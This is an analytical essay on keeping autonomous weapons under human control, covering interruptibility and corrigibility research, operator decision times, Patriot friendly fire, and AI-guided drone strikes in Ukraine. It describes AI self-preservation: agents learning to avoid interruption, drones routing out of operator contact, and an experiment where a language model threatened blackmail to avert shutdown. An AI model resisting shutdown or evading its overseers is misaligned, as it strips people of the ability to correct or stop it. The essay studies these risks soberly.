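A machine that learns by trial and error can come to avoid interruptions without reasoning about its operator. *Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, gives the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. The average reward for going outside is therefore 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers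 wanted it to fetch boxes.

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to treat an interruption as a temporary takeover of the robot's actions and keep it from affecting what the robot learns about the task. Whether this works depends on the learning rule. They compare two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, which both keep a running estimate of how much reward each action leads to. After each step, the rule moves the estimate towards a new value:

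Q-learning: reward + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: reward + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is a number below one that makes later rewards count for less. If we ignore γ, Q-learning's estimate of the value of being outside stays at 1, because its update uses the best action there, fetching a box, even when someone prevents the robot from taking it. Sarsa's estimate falls to 0.5, because its update uses the action actually taken, which half the time is a shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns to behave as if nobody would interrupt it again. Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses the action the robot would have chosen without the interruption.

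A safely interruptible version of Hamilton's drone would gain nothing by destroying the tower, because it would have learned as if the operator would never refuse a target. But it would also not learn from refusals, so it would keep choosing the kinds of target that the operator refused. Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designers have chosen the right reward, but the designers in Hamilton's story had chosen the wrong one.

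Orseau and Armstrong's proof also requires the machine to ignore some stop commands while it is learning, so that interruptions don't keep it from exploring. The share of commands that work rises towards 100 percent over time. On the slower of their two schedules, with its constant set to 1, about 93 percent would work after a million steps. The remaining failure rate is acceptable in a simulation but not with live ammunition. They also leave open whether the approach extends to policy search, a family of methods that adjust a machine's behaviour directly.

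### Corrigibility

Soares and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates when people try to correct it, even though most goals would give it a reason to resist. They set five requirements for a system with a shutdown button. It must shut down when someone presses the button, and it must have no incentive to stop anyone from pressing the button or to get someone to press it. Any other systems it creates must also obey the button. Otherwise, it should pursue its normal goal.

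Rewarding the system for shutting down doesn't meet these requirements by itself. If completing a mission is worth 100 points and shutting down is worth 20, the system gains by preventing the shutdown. If shutting down is worth 200, it gains by provoking one, perhaps by doing something alarming. Armstrong's method, utility indifference, adds a correction that makes the two outcomes worth the same on average:

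Correction = expected value if not stopped − expected value of shutting down

In the first case the correction is 80 points. The system now expects 100 either way, so it would not sacrifice even one point to change its chance of being stopped.

A goal-seeking system would also not give up any points to keep its stop button working. Soares and colleagues imagine such a system writing the software that controls heavy machinery on a building site. If making the machinery obey the button took any extra effort, the system would not do it. Similarly, a lead drone that programs the rest of a swarm could omit the stop command to save a second.

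The correction can also reward a system for having itself shut down. Suppose the system gets 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It then builds an arm that presses the system's shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button stays unpressed only after heads, so the system expects 10 points if it isn't stopped, and the correction gives it the same 10 when it is stopped after tails. A drone with this flaw might have itself shut down whenever a target turned out to be a decoy.

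Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five requirements. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) claims to prove that no single reward function can meet them across a broad class of problems, including problems where the system can tamper with its own reward. The proof concerns systems that maximise one combined reward, so it doesn't rule out other designs.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed one such design, in which the system compares outcomes only when they last equally long and so has no preference for operating longer. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that this can make a system much less useful. In his example, the system can press a button that extends a game and lets it collect more coins. Because its training rewards it for showing no preference between short and long games, it presses the button only about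 half the time, however many extra coins are available. A weapon trained this way might do too little to avoid being shot down.

### Which weapons could behave this way

Soares and colleagues consider it straightforward to make simple systems shut down at the press of a button. It becomes difficult only when a system is autonomous and intelligent enough to consider options such as disabling the button or manipulating the people who control it. Image recognisers, the Patriot software of 2003 and fixed-rule defences such as the Phalanx gun do not compare plans for dealing with their operators. Investigators of the shootdowns described earlier reported no case of a machine acting to avoid being stopped.

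Scharre's *Setting the Rules for AI Warfare* (CNAS, 2026) similarly distinguishes simple automation that its operators did not understand, such as the Patriot, from AI that secretly works against its users, which it describes as a new kind of insider threat.

Planning software could end up avoiding its off-switch because it compares courses of action by their results. Suppose it chooses routes for a group of drones and scores them by the number of targets destroyed. If the drones may keep attacking after they lose contact, routes behind a hill will score higher because an operator's refusals can't reach the drones there. The software would pick those routes even if it didn't model the operator at all. A drone trained by trial and error in simulation could learn to do the same. This is probably more likely than an attack on a communications tower. If the drones held fire whenever they lost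 contact, the hidden routes would no longer score higher.

Thorstad thinks the general case for expecting machines to resist shutdown needs more support. He argues that a system may have several goals, including respect for what people want, that an urgent request to stop is evidence that continuing would do harm, and that trained systems usually apply what they have learned to new situations. But he is writing about AI that might cause human extinction, and his reply is less reassuring for a weapon trained only to destroy targets, which might have no goal that stopping would serve. The failures of radar recognisers in cluttered settings also suggest that good behaviour in training may not carry over to a new battlefield.

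Experiments since 2025 have found that some language models sometimes interfere with attempts to shut them down, according to *ShutdownMod* (2026). In one experiment that Thorstad describes, Anthropic's Claude 4 threatened to reveal a fictional supervisor's affair unless the supervisor cancelled its shutdown. None of these experiments concerned a weapon.

Testing would give developers a chance to catch such behaviour before a weapon entered service. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argues that finding unwanted behaviour is the purpose of testing, and that a drone that attacked its operator in a test would certainly fail the Pentagon's review. He worries that developers will start hiding failures if every failure in testing leads to calls to cancel the weapon.

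Wood is probably right about a failure as obvious as an attack on the operator, but a drone that keeps flying behind hills may just seem to have a poor radio. Testers could check by running the same missions with one operator who approves every attack and another who often refuses. If the drones had learned to avoid refusals, they would lose contact more often with the second operator.

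## What combat shows about speed, jamming and the cost of waiting

An autonomous weapon that does not resist operator control may still leave its operator too little time to stop it. That time depends mainly on how far away the crew can recognise a threat and how fast the threat approaches.

### How long a person has

Suppose a battery classifies an incoming missile when it is 40 kilometres away. The missile flies at 1,000 metres a second, and the battery has to fire before it comes within 10 kilometres.

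Time left = (distance when classified − distance at the last useful shot) / speed

(40,000 − 10,000) / 1,000 = 30 seconds

A sea-skimming missile may fly more slowly, but the curve of the Earth hides it from a ship until it is fairly close. With heights in metres, the ship's radar can see it from roughly this distance:

Radar horizon in kilometres = 4.12 × (√radar height + √missile height)

A radar 20 metres above the water can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. If the missile flies at 300 metres a second and the ship's computer takes 10 seconds to classify it, the missile is then 25 kilometres away, and the crew has 50 seconds before it comes within 10 kilometres of the ship. A supersonic missile flying at 900 metres a second would be 19 kilometres away by then, and the crew would have 10 seconds before it came within the same distance.

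A propeller drone flying at 50 metres a second gives the crew much longer. If they classify it at 8 kilometres and can wait until it is 2 kilometres away, they have two minutes.

The table assumes that one operator needs 20 seconds to check a track and approve a shot, and 8 seconds to veto one for an obvious reason, such as a friendly jet due on that heading. All the figures are invented.

| Threat | Speed | Classified at | Last useful shot | Time left | What the operator can do |
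|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fast missile | 1,000 m/s | 40 km | 10 km | 30 s | Approve |
| Two fast missiles together | 1,000 m/s | 40 km | 10 km | 15 s each | Veto only |
| Subsonic sea-skimmer | 300 m/s | 25 km | 10 km | 50 s | Approve |
| Supersonic sea-skimmer | 900 m/s | 19 km | 10 km | 10 s | Veto only |
| Subsonic missile that got past the ship's interceptors, left to a gun | 300 m/s | 3 km | 1.5 km | 5 s | Neither |
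| One slow drone | 50 m/s | 8 km | 2 km | 120 s | Approve |
| Twenty slow drones together | 50 m/s | 8 km | 2 km | 6 s each | Neither |

Twenty slow drones leave less time for each decision than one supersonic missile does. In the rows marked "neither", the operator could still shut down the whole weapon but could not judge each target.

Earlier warning can give the crew more time. If a radar aircraft reports the supersonic missile's position when the missile is 60 kilometres from the ship, the crew has about 45 seconds instead of 10, which is enough to approve the shot. In *Patriot missiles shield Arabian Peninsula*, an Army news report from the Iraq war, Stutz (2003) credited early warning and shared data with much of the Patriot's success against missiles. But extra time doesn't help much if the crew lacks information about friendly aircraft, as the crew that shot down the Tornado did.

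### How crews run automatic defences

People make most of their decisions about a ship's last-ditch gun before the attack. They choose whether the gun may fire by itself, which directions it covers and when to switch it on. The gun's computer then picks the targets and the moment to fire.

A Patriot crew makes a similar choice between semi-automatic and automatic mode. Hawley calls the automatic logic "brittle", meaning that it is unreliable in unusual or ambiguous situations. His early studies for the Army supported keeping automatic mode off against ordinary aircraft. The designers included the mode anyway, partly because it might be useful in a Cold War emergency, when commanders would accept a much higher risk of error.

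A crew can greatly reduce the danger to friendly aircraft by choosing when to switch a gun to automatic mode. Suppose friendly aircraft cross the gun's sector 12 times a day, at random times. If the gun is in automatic mode all day, it has 12 chances to mistake one for a missile. If the crew uses automatic mode for only 20 minutes a day, a friendly aircraft crosses during that time about once every six days on average.

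The timing of friendly flights can be linked to enemy attacks, though. The Gettysburg fired on returning jets from a carrier group whose strikes had provoked the attack the ship was guarding against. A crew may therefore need automatic mode most when many friendly aircraft are returning.

A crew that switches on automatic mode also approves targets that nobody has seen yet, because the system will fire at whatever its software classifies as a missile until someone switches it off. The crew can limit how long the mode stays on and which part of the sky it covers, but they have little control over any single shot.

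Slow drones often leave enough time to avoid this. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones that needs people only at the last step. Based on the figures in the table, one operator could easily approve an attack on one drone, but approving attacks on twenty at once would take more operators or earlier detection.

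### The Patriot after its second shootdown

Commanders restricted the Patriot after it shot down the US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April 2003, but accounts differ on how far they went. Scharre, writing for CNAS, says the military effectively took the system offline for the rest of the invasion. But Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* says commanders barred crews from putting launchers in fully automatic modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF.

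These accounts may conflict less than they seem to. If Hawley is right that ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to engage manually, a Patriot without automatic mode had lost much of its value against them, even with its radar and launchers still running.

Some people wanted the restrictions to last. An Army briefing recommended operating Patriot manually and avoiding "autonomous fire units", which probably meant batteries cut off from their battalions (reported in Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's former chief weapons tester, argued that crews who couldn't tell a missile from an aeroplane needed "much more restrictive rules of engagement" (Los Angeles Times, *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*).

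The restrictions seem to have reduced protection very little. On 8 April, six days after the second shootdown, Stutz reported that Patriots had destroyed every missile they had targeted. On 29 March, before that shootdown, one missile had flown under the radar and injured two people in Kuwait City. Commanders had put launchers on standby by then, according to Hawley, but a ready launcher could not have hit a missile that the radar had not detected.

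Iraq was a weak opponent, however, and Baghdad fell a week after the F/A-18 was lost. The same restrictions could have done serious harm in 2026. The US Army command responsible for air defence in the Middle East destroyed more than 1,200 missiles and drones in 14 months, according to Aviation Week's *US Army's Air Defense Focus Shifts*. That averages nearly three a day, so two weeks without its batteries would have left about 40 threats to other defences. Attacks come in bursts, so the number in any given two weeks could have been far higher or lower.

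Scharre calls the loss of trust "even more catastrophic" than the shootdowns. The known results in 2003 don't support that comparison, since three airmen died and no account attributes a later death to the restrictions. But the loss of trust did affect pilots. Trench Art quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth as saying that many allied pilots considered the Patriot a greater threat than any Iraqi surface-to-air missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some had to manoeuvre violently, drop chaff and call radar aircraft for help. One F-16 pilot was openly relieved that his side had lost a Patriot radar.

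### Why jamming leads to onboard targeting

Radio jamming can prevent a person from vetoing or aborting an attack even when the target is slow or stationary. Both sides in Ukraine jam each other's drones. A drone that loses its link to the pilot becomes useless unless it can finish the attack by itself.

Many drones can steer themselves through the last part of an attack. A remote pilot selects a target on the video feed, and software keeps the target in view and steers towards it. Kramer (2026) reports in the New York Times article *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that Russia and Ukraine already used AI for this "last mile" in several drone models. The pilot still chooses the target but may lose the ability to abort. If the link fails a kilometre from the target and the drone flies at 25 metres a second, nobody can control it for 40 seconds.

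A few months earlier, Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* had examined systems that could navigate and complete a strike under jamming, but these also required a person to choose the target. Letting the drone choose its own target removes that last human decision.

Jamming of satellite navigation has pushed designers in the same direction. The Russian V2U drone navigates by comparing its camera's view with stored pictures of the terrain. Ukrainian intelligence thinks this is probably a response to Ukraine's disruption of GPS, according to International Business Times' *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reports that newer Shahed-type attack drones carry a similar Nvidia computer, which Ukrainian experts believe can recognise targets too. Navigating and choosing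 a target are separate tasks, but a drone that already has a camera and a fast computer for navigation may need only new software to choose targets.

Armies can sometimes keep human approval despite jamming. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't block, so the pilot can watch and steer until impact. The cable limits how far the drone can fly, and it doesn't protect the pilot. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets, which gives both armies a reason to want drones without pilots even where radio links still work.

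### The Bakhmut test

The main claim that a fully autonomous drone has killed soldiers comes from Kokhanovskyy, the maker of the interceptor battery. He told New Scientist that in 2024 ten quadcopters flew to the front near Bakhmut in "Terminator mode" and killed two Russian soldiers. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". Nobody could see the drones' video or communicate with them, according to AVbrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*.

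The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test, according to *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), a Small Wars Journal article by the defence researcher Gerald Mako. The article says Ukraine officially fields no weapon that selects and attacks targets without a person and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. The drones sent back no video, so the report of two deaths must rest on some other observation. Kokhanovskyy has an interest in the story because he sells drones and wants Ukraine to relax its rules. The claim may still be true, but he is its original source, so an article that says he "confirmed" the killings adds no independent evidence.

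He said the drones would kill everything they found in the area. If his description is accurate, little besides the choice of area protected Ukrainian troops from friendly fire. A Ukrainian patrol that strayed there could not have relied on the software to avoid attacking it, and nobody could have called the drones back.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

The evidence for the Russian strike of 6 July 2026 is better, although much of it comes from Ukrainian officials. A small Molniya drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia, including Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student. Ukrainian commanders and drone experts told Kramer that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that it was meant to choose its exact target there, most likely propane tanks.

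Investigators found no antennas on the drones and said the onboard computer was unencrypted, which let them see the stored terrain images and code that showed which targets the drones were trained to recognise. *NYT* (2026), a summary by the independent Russian news outlet Meduza, adds that the fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

Outsiders have verified part of this. Times reporters photographed Nvidia computers in two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia identified the computers as its Jetson Orin model. But Meduza points out that the Times article does not show wreckage from the drone that killed the three civilians. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at CSIS, called the Nvidia module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. The module shows that a drone could have run recognition software. The code is stronger evidence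 that it did, but Ukrainian officials have described the code and apparently not published it.

It is also unclear whether choosing the wrong target caused the deaths. Kramer reports that the drone hit a wall while navigating towards the station, so its steering may have failed before it selected a tank. A pilot watching live video might have avoided the wall or the people, though pilots also crash drones.

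OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, says the drone "independently selected and struck a gas station", but in Kramer's account, people selected the station and the drone hit a wall on the way. The database labels the entry as AI-generated. Anyone who used it to count incidents would attribute more choice to the machine than the original report supports.

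Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, told the Times that Ukrainian forces were testing similar systems, which select targets independently, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Meduza says no deaths have been reported from the test attacks. The tests appear to conflict with the official policy that Mako describes, unless Ukraine exempts tests.

### Friendly drones and friendly jammers

The published accounts of the Bakhmut, Crimea and Zaporizhzhia operations mention no friendly casualties, but this is weak evidence of safety. Mako notes that drones without a data link may leave no operator logs or video, and an army has little reason to publicise an accident that only it knows about.

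The best-known allegation of automated friendly fire in the war concerns a crewed jet. Trench Art describes unconfirmed reports that a Ukrainian Patriot battery shot down the first F-16 Ukraine lost, in August 2024. Even if a Patriot did hit the jet, that would not show which mode the battery was in or whether its crew approved the shot.

An army can also jam its own drones, because a jammer fills a band of radio frequencies with noise that blocks friendly receivers in range as well as enemy ones. The result depends on what the drone is programmed to do when it loses contact. If it lands or flies home, the army may lose only the mission. If it starts to search for targets, it could do so above the troops whose jammer cut the link, and they could not stop it by radio until they switched the jammer off.

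Units can reduce this risk by telling each other which frequencies they will jam and when. They could also keep the weapon locked until the drone has crossed a line well beyond friendly positions. That lock could fail if satellite navigation were jammed too.

### The case for removing human approval

Against a supersonic missile or a large attack by slow drones, waiting for approval can mean failing to fire in time. A commander who refuses to use automatic mode may save a friendly jet but lose the ship. The argument for automatic mode is strong for defences that have little time to engage a target, and armies accepted it decades ago.

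The drones in Ukraine needed autonomy because a link might fail or because their pilots were in danger, not because they had to act quickly. A petrol station is a fixed target, and nothing in the reports of the Bakhmut test suggests that the soldiers had to be attacked within seconds. Where jamming is heavy, requiring approval for every shot may leave an army with drones that cannot attack.

An enemy may also attack without waiting for human approval. Semafor quotes an unnamed British defence official as saying that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop", and reports that officials in Britain were considering whether to drop the requirement that people always choose the targets. If only one side's drones can attack through jamming, the side that insists on approval will lose more soldiers. But this reasoning applies to both sides, and Mako warns that each would then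 automate further in response to the other, until exchanges of fire escalated faster than anyone could calm them.

Supporters of autonomy also argue that some of these weapons would replace unguided weapons rather than careful pilots. Kramer reports that some experts think weapons should eventually be required to have AI, because ordinary shells and unguided bombs cannot detect what they are about to hit. An artillery shell will land on a friendly patrol that has moved into the target area, whereas a drone that recognises the patrol could hold fire, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. This is a good argument where a drone replaces a shell and can identify friendly forces. A drone that attacks everything it finds lacks that advantage and may also search a larger area than the shell would have hit.

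### The case for keeping it

Ramos, the former Ranger officer, argues for human judgement in ground combat. A child crouching by a road might be playing, hiding, injured or planting a bomb, and soldiers use context and behaviour to tell which. He thinks AI cannot replace that judgement and that more data will not solve the problem. He does want AI to help. He believes software that compared sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have prevented the order that wounded two of his men in 2009.

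His own accident also weakens the argument, because it shows that even an experienced officer with good information can make the wrong decision. A machine might not have done better, since it would have received the same misleading reports. Nobody has compared soldiers and software in the same cluttered fighting.

Accountability is a separate reason to keep a person involved. After the shooting, Ramos told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it. Nobody could say that as simply about the Zaporizhzhia strike. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, argues that its operators chose a category of target rather than a particular victim. International criminal law usually requires intent, so he thinks prosecutors would struggle to convict a commander whose drone killed someone unforeseeably after losing contact. Others reply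 that whoever launches a weapon remains responsible for it.

Armies can punish negligence in friendly fire cases without proving intent, so the accountability gap may be smaller there. The greater danger is that they blame someone who had no real chance to intervene. Hawley thought an Army board did this to the tactical director after the loss of the F/A-18. Requiring a person's approval improves accountability only if that person has the time and information to refuse.

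Allies also need to know how each other's weapons will behave. Mako argues that highly autonomous American weapons could cause friction in coalitions without shared definitions and standards. The pilots who feared the Patriot in 2003 experienced this directly. Allies can plan around a battery that needs a person's approval to fire at aircraft, or around drones confined to a known area, but only if they have been told about those rules.

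Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, called machines that decide whom to strike "a risk for the whole world". A senior American special operations officer, unnamed in Semafor's report, said more narrowly that troops must be "careful" that AI "will deliver violence only where we intend it". That could mean that a person must approve each shot, or that a person can set limits beforehand.

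### Approving an area and a time

As a compromise, a commander could approve an area, a period and a type of target, and let the weapon attack within those limits. The weapon would then need no live link, and nobody would have to make a decision within seconds. Crews of automatic defences already work this way, and so did the people who launched the quadcopters near Bakhmut, if Kokhanovskyy's account is true.

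The compromise protects friendly forces only as long as they stay out of the area. Suppose a lost or redirected patrol enters a given square once every 10 hours on average, at random times. Then:

Chance that a patrol enters = 1 − e^(−time in hours / 10)

The chance that a mission coincides with a patrol is about 3 percent if the mission lasts 20 minutes and 26 percent if it lasts three hours. A short time limit therefore helps a lot, but across fifty 20-minute missions, the chance that at least one coincides with a patrol is still about 81 percent. The patrol might survive even then, since the drone has to find it and attack.

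A commander can reduce the risk further by approving attacks only on types of equipment that friendly forces don't use. A type of enemy radar that no ally uses is a fairly safe choice. Approving attacks on any T-72 in Ukraine would be much riskier, because both armies have them, and approving attacks on any person would be riskier still.

The area limit also fails if the drone is in the wrong place. Stored terrain pictures can help when satellite navigation is jammed, but they may no longer match the ground after heavy shelling or snow. The Zaporizhzhia drone apparently reached the right neighbourhood but hit a wall.

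Castellanos-Jankiewicz objects that nobody sees the target before such a drone loses contact, although the law requires attackers to verify their targets. His objection is strongest in a city, where civilians come and go, and weaker at sea or over a stretch of front that both sides have abandoned. A commander who has just checked such an area and approves attacks there for 20 minutes knows much more about what the drone will find than one who approves attacks in a town for a day.

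Approval by area works best as a fallback. While the link holds, the drone can request approval before each attack, as Kokhanovskyy's interceptors would. If the link fails, it can attack only in an area that a commander has approved in advance. This would prevent some attacks in jammed areas close to friendly troops, where a mistaken attack is also most likely to kill them.

### What nobody has counted

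Armies publish very few of the numbers needed to compare these choices. The US Army command's figure of 1,200 threats destroyed covers only successes. To work out an error rate, outsiders would also need to know how often its batteries fired at something friendly, how often crews vetoed a shot, and which mode each battery was using.

A simple count of errors would be useful. If the command could show that none of 1,200 independent engagements had hit a friend, statisticians could be 95 percent confident that the true rate was below about one in 400, much better than the Patriot's rate of two in 11 in 2003. The count could only show whether automatic mode was safer than human approval if the command reported the two separately.

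Secrecy also delays evidence for years. In Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (winter 2026), Adam Ropelewski wrote that there was no evidence that any nation had used an AI weapon without a human in the loop. If Kokhanovskyy is telling the truth, one had already done so in 2024, but the public did not hear of it until June 2026.

Successful stops are the hardest to count. A battery's computer can record that an operator vetoed a shot, but someone still has to find out whether the target was friendly. An operator can't veto an attack by a drone that flies without a link, so no veto is recorded. If the drone attacks its own side, the wreckage may be the only evidence of what it was trying to hit.
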